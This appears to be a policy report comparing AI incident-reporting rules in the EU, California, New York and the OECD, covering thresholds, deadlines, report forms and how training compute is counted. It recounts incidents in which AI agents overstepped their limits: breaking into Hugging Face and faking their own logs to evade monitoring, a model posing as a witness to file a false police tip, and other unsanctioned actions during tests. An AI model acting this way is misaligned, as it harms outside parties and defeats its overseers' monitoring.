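In practice, the gap in testing is still large, because most things that go wrong in a test injure nobody. CNA notes that an American company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaks and no investor or consumer is harmed. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes explicitly include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

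### When Article 73 starts to apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation's effect on Article 73 is easy to misunderstand.

The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI. According to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk obligations for Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the obligations because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

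The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and the amended list of dates does not mention it, so it falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gave the same date for the Article 73 obligations before the Omnibus.

But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 applies to a system, its provider seems to have no duty to report. This is not explicit in the Omnibus, but its recital on machinery supports the reading. The recital lists Article 73 among the requirements that machinery law must reflect by 2 August 2028, partly to match the start of the high-risk rules. It is therefore likely that Article 73 has formally applied since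 August 2026 but will not require any reports until December 2027.

Many high-risk systems will stay outside the reporting duty for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. A hospital tool that went on sale in 2026 and never changed significantly might therefore cause an injury in 2029 without any duty to report it under Article 73.

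Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 and a template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. No final version appears to have been published by the end of November 2026, so companies still have to rely on a draft for the meaning of words such as "malfunction".

The reporting duty in Article 55 already applies, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has had formal powers to investigate and enforce it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

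### Two cases

OpenAI's agents were active outside its systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. They compromised parts of the live systems that run Hugging Face's service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), reports that the intrusion also extended to accounts on several other online services. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and that the internal model was mainly responsible.

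Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. OpenAI informed the public and the EU's AI Office, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency services office, Cal OES, said at the hearing on 10 August that the event fell below the state's threshold.

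The second case is invented. In January 2028 a private hospital in Lyon installs a new AI tool that ranks patients in the emergency department by urgency. A small company makes the tool with a modest model trained on patient records. The tool ranks a woman with a burst appendix as non-urgent. The nurse accepts the ranking, the woman waits six hours, and she loses part of her bowel to the infection. In this example, the same tool also makes the same mistake in Sacramento.

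| Rule | Breach of Hugging Face | Injury from the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable. Agents under test for hacking are not a high-risk system. | Reportable, since a malfunction led to serious harm to health. Exceptions apply to older tools and some medical devices. |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Reported, but the duty is disputed. The main model was unreleased and the harm is hard to classify. | Not reportable, unless the tool runs on a general-purpose model with systemic risk. |
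| California SB 53 | Not reportable, according to Cal OES. The deception category is arguable. | Not reportable. The tool is not a frontier model, and nobody lost control of it. |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Not in force in July 2026. California's wording would give the same result. | Not reportable, for the same reasons as in California. |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Not in force in July 2026. Essentially the same wording as California. | Not reportable, for the same reasons as in California. |
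| OECD definition (voluntary) | An incident, if the break-in counts as harm to property or critical infrastructure. | An incident, through injury to a person's health. |

#### Why California received no report on Hugging Face

The breach injured nobody, so it does not fall under the first or third category of SB 53. The third category sounds most like the event, because OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The second category requires harm approaching 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and no official account suggests harm close to that scale.

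It is less clear whether the event fits the fourth category. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Falsifying logs looks like deception that subverts the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations that elicit deception may not apply, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. The behaviour must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no scale for measuring that increase. Agents that hide their tracks while breaking into another company arguably demonstrate it, but a hunt for test answers arguably tells us little about mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena, as noted earlier, doubt that the event qualifies.

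Snow gave the state's view before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have had the evidence most relevant to the fourth category. In September a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is true, but it doesn't address the deception point. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

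#### Why Europe did receive one

The wording of the AI Act gives OpenAI two arguments that it had no duty to report. The first is that its internal research model was never on the market. This argument is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the incident and was publicly available. Article 55 requires a provider of such a model to report "relevant information about serious incidents", as act legal quotes it, and that phrase does not obviously limit the duty to incidents that the released model caused alone.

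The other, stronger argument concerns the harm. Nobody died, and the disruption was hardly irreversible, since Hugging Face shut the intrusion down within days. Hugging Face is important to researchers but is not obviously critical infrastructure. A breach of fundamental rights would be plausible if the agents had taken personal data, but according to a summary in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, they stole no customer data. That leaves serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the event, whereas Herbosch considers it reportable.

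OpenAI also had reason to report because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code has a separate category for cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in at another company fits it whether or not a server counts as property. The code is voluntary, but the Commission uses it as a standard for compliance with the Act, so a signatory that ignored a cybersecurity breach would risk trouble with the regulator.

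California and the EU thus differ less because of their statutes than because of the voluntary code that supplements the EU's. SB 53 has no companion document under which a break-in counts as a reportable event. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office later used its new powers, judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opening an investigation.

#### Why the triage injury falls the other way

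Annex III of the AI Act classes systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare as high-risk, and the Lyon tool is one of them. The Act covers harm that a malfunction causes indirectly, so the harm still counts even though the nurse decided to follow the ranking. A wrong ranking seems to be a malfunction, because the Commission's draft guidelines give misclassifications as an example, according to Hunton. Losing part of one's bowel is serious harm by any ordinary standard.

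In some cases, the AI Act would not require a report of the injury. Article 111(2) would exempt the same tool if it had gone on sale in 2026 and its design had not changed since. If the tool is legally a medical device, its maker must report the injury under EU medical device law, and Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. A regulator would then still learn of the woman's injury, but a count of AI Act reports alone would leave it out.

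In Sacramento, the maker has no reporting duty under SB 53. Its model is far below the law's compute threshold, and it has neither the revenue nor the kind of product that the legislature had in mind. Even if the tool ran on a frontier model, the injury would probably not qualify, because the tool did its assigned job badly. If the model had gone on reordering the queue after staff switched it off, and the delay had injured her, the injury would fit the third category much better. The AI Act's trigger depends mostly on the result, while SB 53's depends on how the injury came about, and a simple mistake by a model is not one of the listed causes.

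### How far the OECD definition would close the gap

The OECD definition covers both cases more easily because it omits most of the conditions on which the laws differ. It applies to any AI system, whatever its use or size. It includes harm from an AI system's development, so it covers tests on unreleased models. It also omits the AI Act's "serious" and "irreversible", although the OECD based its working definition partly on the EU's, according to *AI Act Incident Notification*.

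The triage injury is then straightforward. The Hugging Face breach is still a little uncertain, because someone has to decide what was harmed. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its AI Incidents Monitor, classifies the breach as an incident on the ground that it disrupted critical infrastructure. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's content as its official view. Harm to property is probably a better basis, since Hugging Face had to investigate and repair compromised systems. If an authority decided that an intrusion without theft or lasting damage caused no harm, the OECD would classify the breach as a hazard, and a law that copied only the OECD's definition of an incident would again fail to cover it.

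The same definition would not cover the agents' takeover of the German wiki, where nobody has shown any harm. It would also cover many cases that no frontier regulator wants reported. If every emergency department had to report each patient who suffered slightly because a ranking made them wait too long, the office receiving the reports would spend most of its time on minor injuries. The EU's word "serious" excludes those cases, and a law for hospital tools has good reason to keep the word.

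A smaller change would have made the Hugging Face case clearly reportable in both California and the EU. Each could add an AI agent's unauthorised access to someone else's computer systems to its list of reportable results, even if the model is not on the market and nothing was stolen. The code of practice already comes close to this for the companies that signed it. The triage injury would still be reportable in the EU but not under SB 53, which is defensible as long as another American rule, such as the one for medical devices, covers the injured patient.

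## Deadlines, report contents and recipients

Once a company decides an event is reportable, it must work out how long it has to report, what to include and where to send the report. The main rules differ on all three, and the differences matter most in the first three days, when the company knows least about what happened.

### How long a developer has

| Rule | First report due | When the clock starts | Completing the report later | Recipient |
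|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Awareness of the incident, but the report is due at once if a causal link becomes likely sooner | The provider may file an incomplete first report | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious harm | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office |
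| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery of the incident | The developer may file an amended report | Cal OES, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases | Reasonable belief or determination that an incident occurred | Probably as in California, whose wording New York largely follows | Department of Financial Services |

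These deadlines all run from when the company knows something, not from when the event happens, and the rules differ on what it has to know. Article 73 is the strictest in this respect, because its 2, 10 and 15 days are outer limits. A provider that finds a likely link between its system and the harm on the third day cannot wait until the fifteenth to report the incident.

New York's starting point for the deadline is the least certain. The RAISE Act as first passed gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. According to Governor Hochul's office's announcement of the agreed amendments, the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident occurred. A developer can reach that determination days after forming a reasonable belief, so a cautious developer would count from the belief.

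Under the statute, California's 24-hour rule covers incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues describe it this way, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes it once this way and once as covering incidents that involve death or serious injury. If a model has already caused a death and nobody else is in danger, the developer has 15 days to tell California, while the EU allows ten. A large developer that misses the deadline risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

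California may shorten its 15-day reporting deadline. An expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state cut it to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The change would bring California's deadline much closer to New York's, though the two would still differ.

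### One incident under all four rules

Suppose instead that a frontier developer supplies the triage tool in Lyon and runs it on its own model, and that the tool is not legally a medical device. Staff switch the tool off, but it keeps reordering the queue, and a patient who waits six hours is permanently injured. The hospital calls the developer at 9 a.m. on Monday 10 January 2028. The developer has lost control of a frontier model and someone has been hurt, which meets the incident definitions in California and New York. The injury is also a serious incident in the EU.

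| Filing | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Thursday 13 January, 9 a.m. | Department of Financial Services |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Tuesday 25 January, or as soon as a causal link is likely | AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Tuesday 25 January | AI Office |
| California | Tuesday 25 January | Cal OES |

The AI Office appears twice because of an amendment to the AI Act. Under Article 75(1a), a provider that builds a system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). Reports under the code of practice already go to the AI Office. If a French software firm had built the tool on another company's model, the firm would report to a French authority and the model's developer to the AI Office, and each might know only part of what happened.

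Small changes in the facts would change the deadlines. If the patient dies, both EU reports are due by Thursday 20 January, while California's deadline stays the same. If the tool is still running in other hospitals and nobody can stop it, both states require a report by 9 a.m. on Tuesday 11 January. California's urgent report would go to an authority with jurisdiction over the danger, which for a hospital in Lyon presumably means a French one.

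At present the developer writes four first reports, and eight documents in all if each needs completing later. If all the recipients accepted the same first report, filed by the shortest applicable deadline, with the rest to follow in stages, the developer would write one short report by Thursday and one full report when the investigation ends. An update in between would bring the total to three. If the developer resolved the problem on Monday 31 January, the final report would be due by Friday 31 March under the code's 60-day limit, and the same text could serve as the final report for the other recipients.

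Much of the harmonisation is possible without changing any deadline, because a report that meets the earliest deadline also meets the later ones. Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report, and California allows amendments. The main obstacle to sending every recipient the same text is that the forms and portals differ.

The rule also has drawbacks. Three of the four first reports would arrive up to 12 days earlier than required and contain less information. The strictest jurisdiction would also set the deadline for all the others. If California adopted its panel's 48-hour deadline, the shared first report would be due on Wednesday, even in Europe, where no legislator had chosen that date. A better version might fix the common period in advance, for example at 72 hours, and allow shorter periods only for ongoing dangers.

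### Time to detect and time to notify

All of these deadlines assume that the company has noticed the incident. In a Philadelphia case, noticing took up most of the time between the incident and the report to police. According to police department dates in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model used a police website to submit a tip about an unsolved killing on 18 July 2026, posing as someone who might have seen a person matching the description. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

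It therefore took Anthropic 72 days to detect the incident and nine more to notify the police, who called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine days between detection and notification. If a 48-hour deadline had run from discovery, the police would have known by 30 September, 74 days after the tip instead of 81. Nine days is within California's current limit and over New York's, but neither law would have required a report about a tip that hurt nobody.

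The model was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police website treated the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it and nobody outside Anthropic raised an alarm. After discovering the incident, the company ended the automated test and added another check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). An OpenAI model's upload of its own file as a source went unnoticed for even longer, about seven months.

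If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, companies have no incentive to monitor more closely, because those with poor monitoring discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports. Starting the deadline at the incident itself would not help much, since companies cannot report what they have not found. Legislators could instead require reports to include the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that authorities can see how long detection took and compare companies. The European Commission's form has fields for the start, end and detection dates, while SB 53 requires only the date of the incident.

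Sidhu and colleagues want companies to set targets for their average time to detection and to take further steps, such as an external audit, when they miss those targets. Automatic monitoring will not be enough to meet them. In a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite of failures in generative AI cloud services, people rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

A company that detects an incident late may also have lost the evidence. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, for instance by planting material in its memory. A company that kept logs for six months and took seven to notice an incident would have to report it without a record of how it began.

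### What the forms ask for

The table below compares three lists of required information with the OECD's 29 criteria, grouped where several cover the same subject. The first list is the Commission's draft form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it. They cite it under the title of the template for general-purpose models, but it has fields for serial numbers and firmware versions, so it is probably the one for high-risk systems. The other two are in the EU code and California's SB 53. New York's list is similar to California's.

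| OECD criterion | Commission's form | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the incident | Match | Match | Match |
| Date | Match | Match | Match |
| System's name and version | Match | Partly: the model involved | No counterpart |
| How the system relates to the incident | Partly: open questions on what went wrong | Partly: free text on the chain of events | Partly: reasons the event qualifies |
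| Type of harm | Match | Match | Partly: reasons the event qualifies |
| Severity level, from hazard to disaster | Partly: a different measure | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| People affected | Partly: mainly users | Match | No counterpart |
| Part played by the data or the model | Partly: in the final report | Partly: in the final report | No counterpart |
| Autonomy and interaction with other AI systems | No counterpart | No counterpart | No counterpart |
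| How widely the system is in use | No counterpart | No counterpart | Partly: whether the incident involved internal use |

Only the description and the date match everywhere. These two fields are enough to tell whether two offices have received reports about the same event, but not to add up the harm. The severity row is the hardest to use for common statistics, because the OECD's form requires it and none of the legal lists uses the same levels. An authority could assign the level itself after reading the report, which would also keep companies from grading their own incidents.

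Some legal fields have no counterpart in the OECD's form. Reports under SB 53 must explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which only makes sense under a law with a threshold. Reports under the code include the developer's recommendations to the authorities, and the final report must mention related patterns, such as near misses. Any common form would need a small national annex for such fields.

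California's list is very short. A developer could meet it with a date, a paragraph and a yes or no on internal use, with no separate field for the model's name. A company can write such a report within hours, but if it never files an amendment, Cal OES has little to compare with other reports.

The OECD's form covers autonomy and interaction between AI systems, the features that mattered most in the Hugging Face hack, but none of the three legal lists has a field for them. Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The answers included the agent's memory and who read or wrote to it, its level of autonomy, the tools it used and its messages to other agents. They recommend describing the incident as a sequence of steps, because a single input and output seldom explains what an agent did. They studied attacks on agents, but think the same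 description could serve for incidents that agents cause.

More detailed reports also create risks. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. A central collection of working methods for subverting agents would be valuable to attackers. This is one reason to keep the first report short and have the company hold the full logs until an investigator asks for them.

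### Facts that nobody has in the first days

Even a clear form can ask for information that the reporter cannot know yet. Sidhu and colleagues name two such fields, the number of users harmed and whether the harm can be undone, and suggest making them optional at first or moving them to a later report. In the Lyon example, the developer would know by Monday that one patient had been injured, but would need the hospital's records to find out how many others had waited too long.

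The dates of an incident can be hard to establish. The Commission does not define the end of an incident, which might be when the developer fixed the system or when the harm stopped. If a medical AI tool stopped working in January and a patient it had harmed needed another operation in March, one company might report January as the end date and another March. Agents add a technical difficulty because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, they may run in parallel on computers whose clocks show different times.

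The forms also differ in how early reporters are expected to explain an incident. The Commission begins with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. The OECD form offers detailed categories from the start, such as overreliance, misuse and human error. Categories are easier to count than open answers, but a reporter who has to choose one on the second day may guess, and the guess may stay in the statistics.

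Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for incident reports. The reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the recipient assigns a number that links the reports. For dates, numbers of people and economic damage, the reporter ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The template defines the end date as the day the systems returned to normal functioning. A first report would cover the system and its use, the main types of harm, the incident's approximate scale and the suspected causes.

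In the Lyon case, the developer could file this on Thursday, giving the start date, marking the number of patients as unknown and listing a model fault as the suspected cause. New York would get its report on time, and the other offices could wait for the follow-up under the same report number.

The template is a proposal, and the paper includes no trial in which companies filled it in under pressure. The template concentrates on systems already in use, so it would suit the hospital tool better than agents that escape during a test. It covers the level of autonomy and connections to outside tools, but only as free text. The tick boxes for uncertainty are probably the easiest part to adopt, since an authority can add them to an existing form without changing what triggers a report.

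### What authorities do with the reports

In the EU, a national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures, such as a recall, within seven days and must notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect them. The AI Office can investigate a developer whose report it finds inadequate, as it did with OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack.

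Cal OES reviews developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents.

Elsewhere, reports often go to an office set up for another purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and finds that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Reporting duties mostly use channels created under older regimes, and they apply to the companies those regimes already covered, such as supervised firms that use AI.

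A reporting duty that uses an existing channel is likely to inherit that channel's deadline as well as its recipient, and the deadline was set for another kind of event. For example, EU data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, but a leak is often easier to recognise than a faulty ranking or an agent that has gone beyond its task. The company that has to report may also be a bank or a hospital with no access to the model's logs. Aligning the deadlines of frontier laws would therefore leave many reporting periods unchanged in countries that rely on existing channels.

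Whoever receives the reports has to decide which ones need attention first. Ziosi and her co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, advise California to decide early how to triage incident information. They expect early design choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of the co-authors, Michael Chen, has since moved to Cal OES.

The office has probably had few reports to sort so far, because few events meet the definition, but that could change quickly. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor asked in September for ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs.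 If other testers find a similar rate, a broad definition could produce dozens of reports from a single round of tests, most of them about minor incidents.

It would make sense to first pick out incidents in which the faulty model is still running, at the same developer or its customers, because a fast response can still prevent harm. Most other reports are useful mainly for learning and can wait until somebody has time to compare them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that mechanisms that treat them as one do neither job well.

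California's present rules mix emergency response with learning from incidents. A report that arrives after 15 days is usually too late for an emergency office to act on, but it can still show what went wrong. If the report arrived within 48 hours, the office might be able to warn hospitals that use the same tool, provided it has staff who can understand the report and know whom to call. Without such staff, California would get an earlier, less complete report, and the hospitals would be no safer.

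## How training compute is counted

California's incident rules bind a company only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. In the EU, the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models normally begin at 10^25. Developers make their own estimates of whether they exceed these thresholds. Two honest developers can reach different totals for the same model if they use different methods or disagree about which work counts as training.

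### Two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two methods. A developer can work from the model itself:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula counts every token the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

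A developer can also work from its chips:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak achieved

The last term is necessary because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. Calculating compute from the model gives 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 1.2 × 10^12 parameters in total and used a quarter of them for each token, using the total would give 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the correct figure.

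The developer used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations. They performed 35 percent of that, which again gives 5.4 × 10^25.

A training run of 5.4 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^25 operations on later training, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 and the model passes California's threshold too, although neither stage would have done so alone.

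Real estimates seldom agree so closely. The hardware formula is very sensitive to the share of peak performance the chips achieve. At 50 percent, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the 90-day run would come to 7.8 × 10^25. Chips also do work that the other formula omits. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. The Commission does not require developers to count this recomputation, so a developer who starts from chip time can subtract it, along with any time the chips spent testing the model.

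### What counts as training

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular all compute that directly updates its parameters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends seven voluntary principles for developers.

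| Choice | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | All operations count equally | Integer and floating-point operations, with no weighting | All operations count equally |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Not counted | No express rule | Not counted |
| Synthetic data | Counted, unless the data is public | No express rule | No express rule |
| Reinforcement learning after pre-training | Counted, except the training of separate reward models | Counted | No express rule |
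| Fine-tuning by another company | Can make that company a provider, above one third of the original compute | Unclear | No express rule |
| Distillation | Training of the larger model not counted | No express rule | No express rule |
| Merged models | Compute of all the merged parts counted | No express rule | Counted if the developer trains the combination further |

All three sources treat number formats almost identically. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and they typically perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The Forum counts both alike because it regards the total number of operations as the main driver of capability. A developer using the hardware formula must therefore enter the peak speed for the format it used, or the result may be wrong by a factor of two. California explicitly includes integer operations, while the AI Act's threshold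 refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission's instruction to count all operations equally probably removes that difference.

**Failed and exploratory runs.** Under the Commission's approach, compute does not count if it helps only through the lessons people learn from it. If a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on trial runs and 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the final run, it reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A crash during the final run is harder to classify. If engineers restart from a saved copy, the compute used between saving that copy and the crash presumably does not count, because the resulting training is lost.

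In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and software adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that worked. The model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the 5 × 10^25 of later training in the example was reinforcement learning, and the model learned from every token it wrote, a quarter of that compute, 1.25 × 10^25, went into writing. A developer who omitted it would report 9.2 × 10^25 and stay below California's threshold. The European Commission's general rule seems to require developers to count it. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning without specifying whether it means the writing, the training or both, though "computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers both.

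**Synthetic data and distillation.** Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often using the larger model's answers. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model but counts the compute used to generate data that is not public, including rejected samples. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten therefore counts the compute for all 100.

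Read literally, the exemption for public data lets a company lower a model's compute count by publishing the data it generated for training. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate the data for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold of 10^25. If the company published the data, the count would fall to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the model would be the same. The Commission exempts public data because a developer who collects text from the internet may be unable to tell which of it came from a model.

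**Fine-tuning by others.** The European Commission regards a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. For the 5.4 × 10^25 model, a third is 1.8 × 10^25. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

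California's rule is harder to apply. If a second company downloads the 5.4 × 10^25 model and adds 5 × 10^25 operations of training, the finished model passes 10^26. But California defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person has used or intends to use, and neither company has used that much. On this reading, the finished model would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer.

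Developers sometimes merge separately trained models by averaging their parameters. Two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would count as 1.2 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and pass the European threshold. The Frontier Model Forum treats a combination as one model only if the developer trains it jointly, at least in part. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter therefore count as two models, and two models averaged without further training would seem to count separately too.

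The Forum also recommends that a developer with several versions of one base model report only the best version in each six-month period. The Commission instead treats everything the original provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's life, and expects the provider to keep monitoring total compute after release. It is unclear whether a provider with two versions should add their compute together.

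Most of these disagreements would matter less if developers reported the parts as well as the total. An EU notification needs one compute figure and a description of how the developer estimated it. In the worked example, the developer could also list 5.4 × 10^25 for the main run, 1.25 × 10^25 for generating the model's answers and 3.75 × 10^25 for learning from them. Each authority could then add up the parts its law counts, and old reports would still be usable if the rules changed.

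### How large the error is

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30 percent, partly because developers often have to estimate before training is complete. At that margin, a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the European threshold. The Commission also asks for two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the margin allows. The Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent tolerance covers only the small operations that a developer leaves out of its formula to keep it simple. SB 53 sets no margin, so a company that estimates 9 × 10^25 has to decide for itself how much uncertainty is acceptable.

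Outsiders can estimate training compute much less precisely. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates it for models whose developers do not publish it. Its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 based on the company's comments about cost. For the larger Claude Opus 4, the estimate is 1.5 × 10^26 and the probable range starts at 5 × 10^25. An outsider with only these figures could not be sure whether Opus 4 is above California's threshold.

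The forum post *FLOP around and find out* points out that the existing thresholds rest entirely on developers' own reports, which would not be enough for a treaty between rival countries. These reports may not be enough for California either, because its Legislature has told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can check them. An authority could make some progress by asking for both the chip figure and the model figure, because a large gap between them would be a reason to ask what the developer had left out.

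### Compute as a sign of capability

Even a perfect count of training compute is useful only if more compute means a more capable model. That was a reasonable assumption when the EU drafted the AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the long main run on a large body of data, then took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. More compute meant a larger model and more data, and usually better results. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

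GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known exception to the old pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. This is an inference, because OpenAI had not published either model's training compute.

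Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage after pre-training. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made extra post-training far more productive, so a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's rough cost example, a developer who once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

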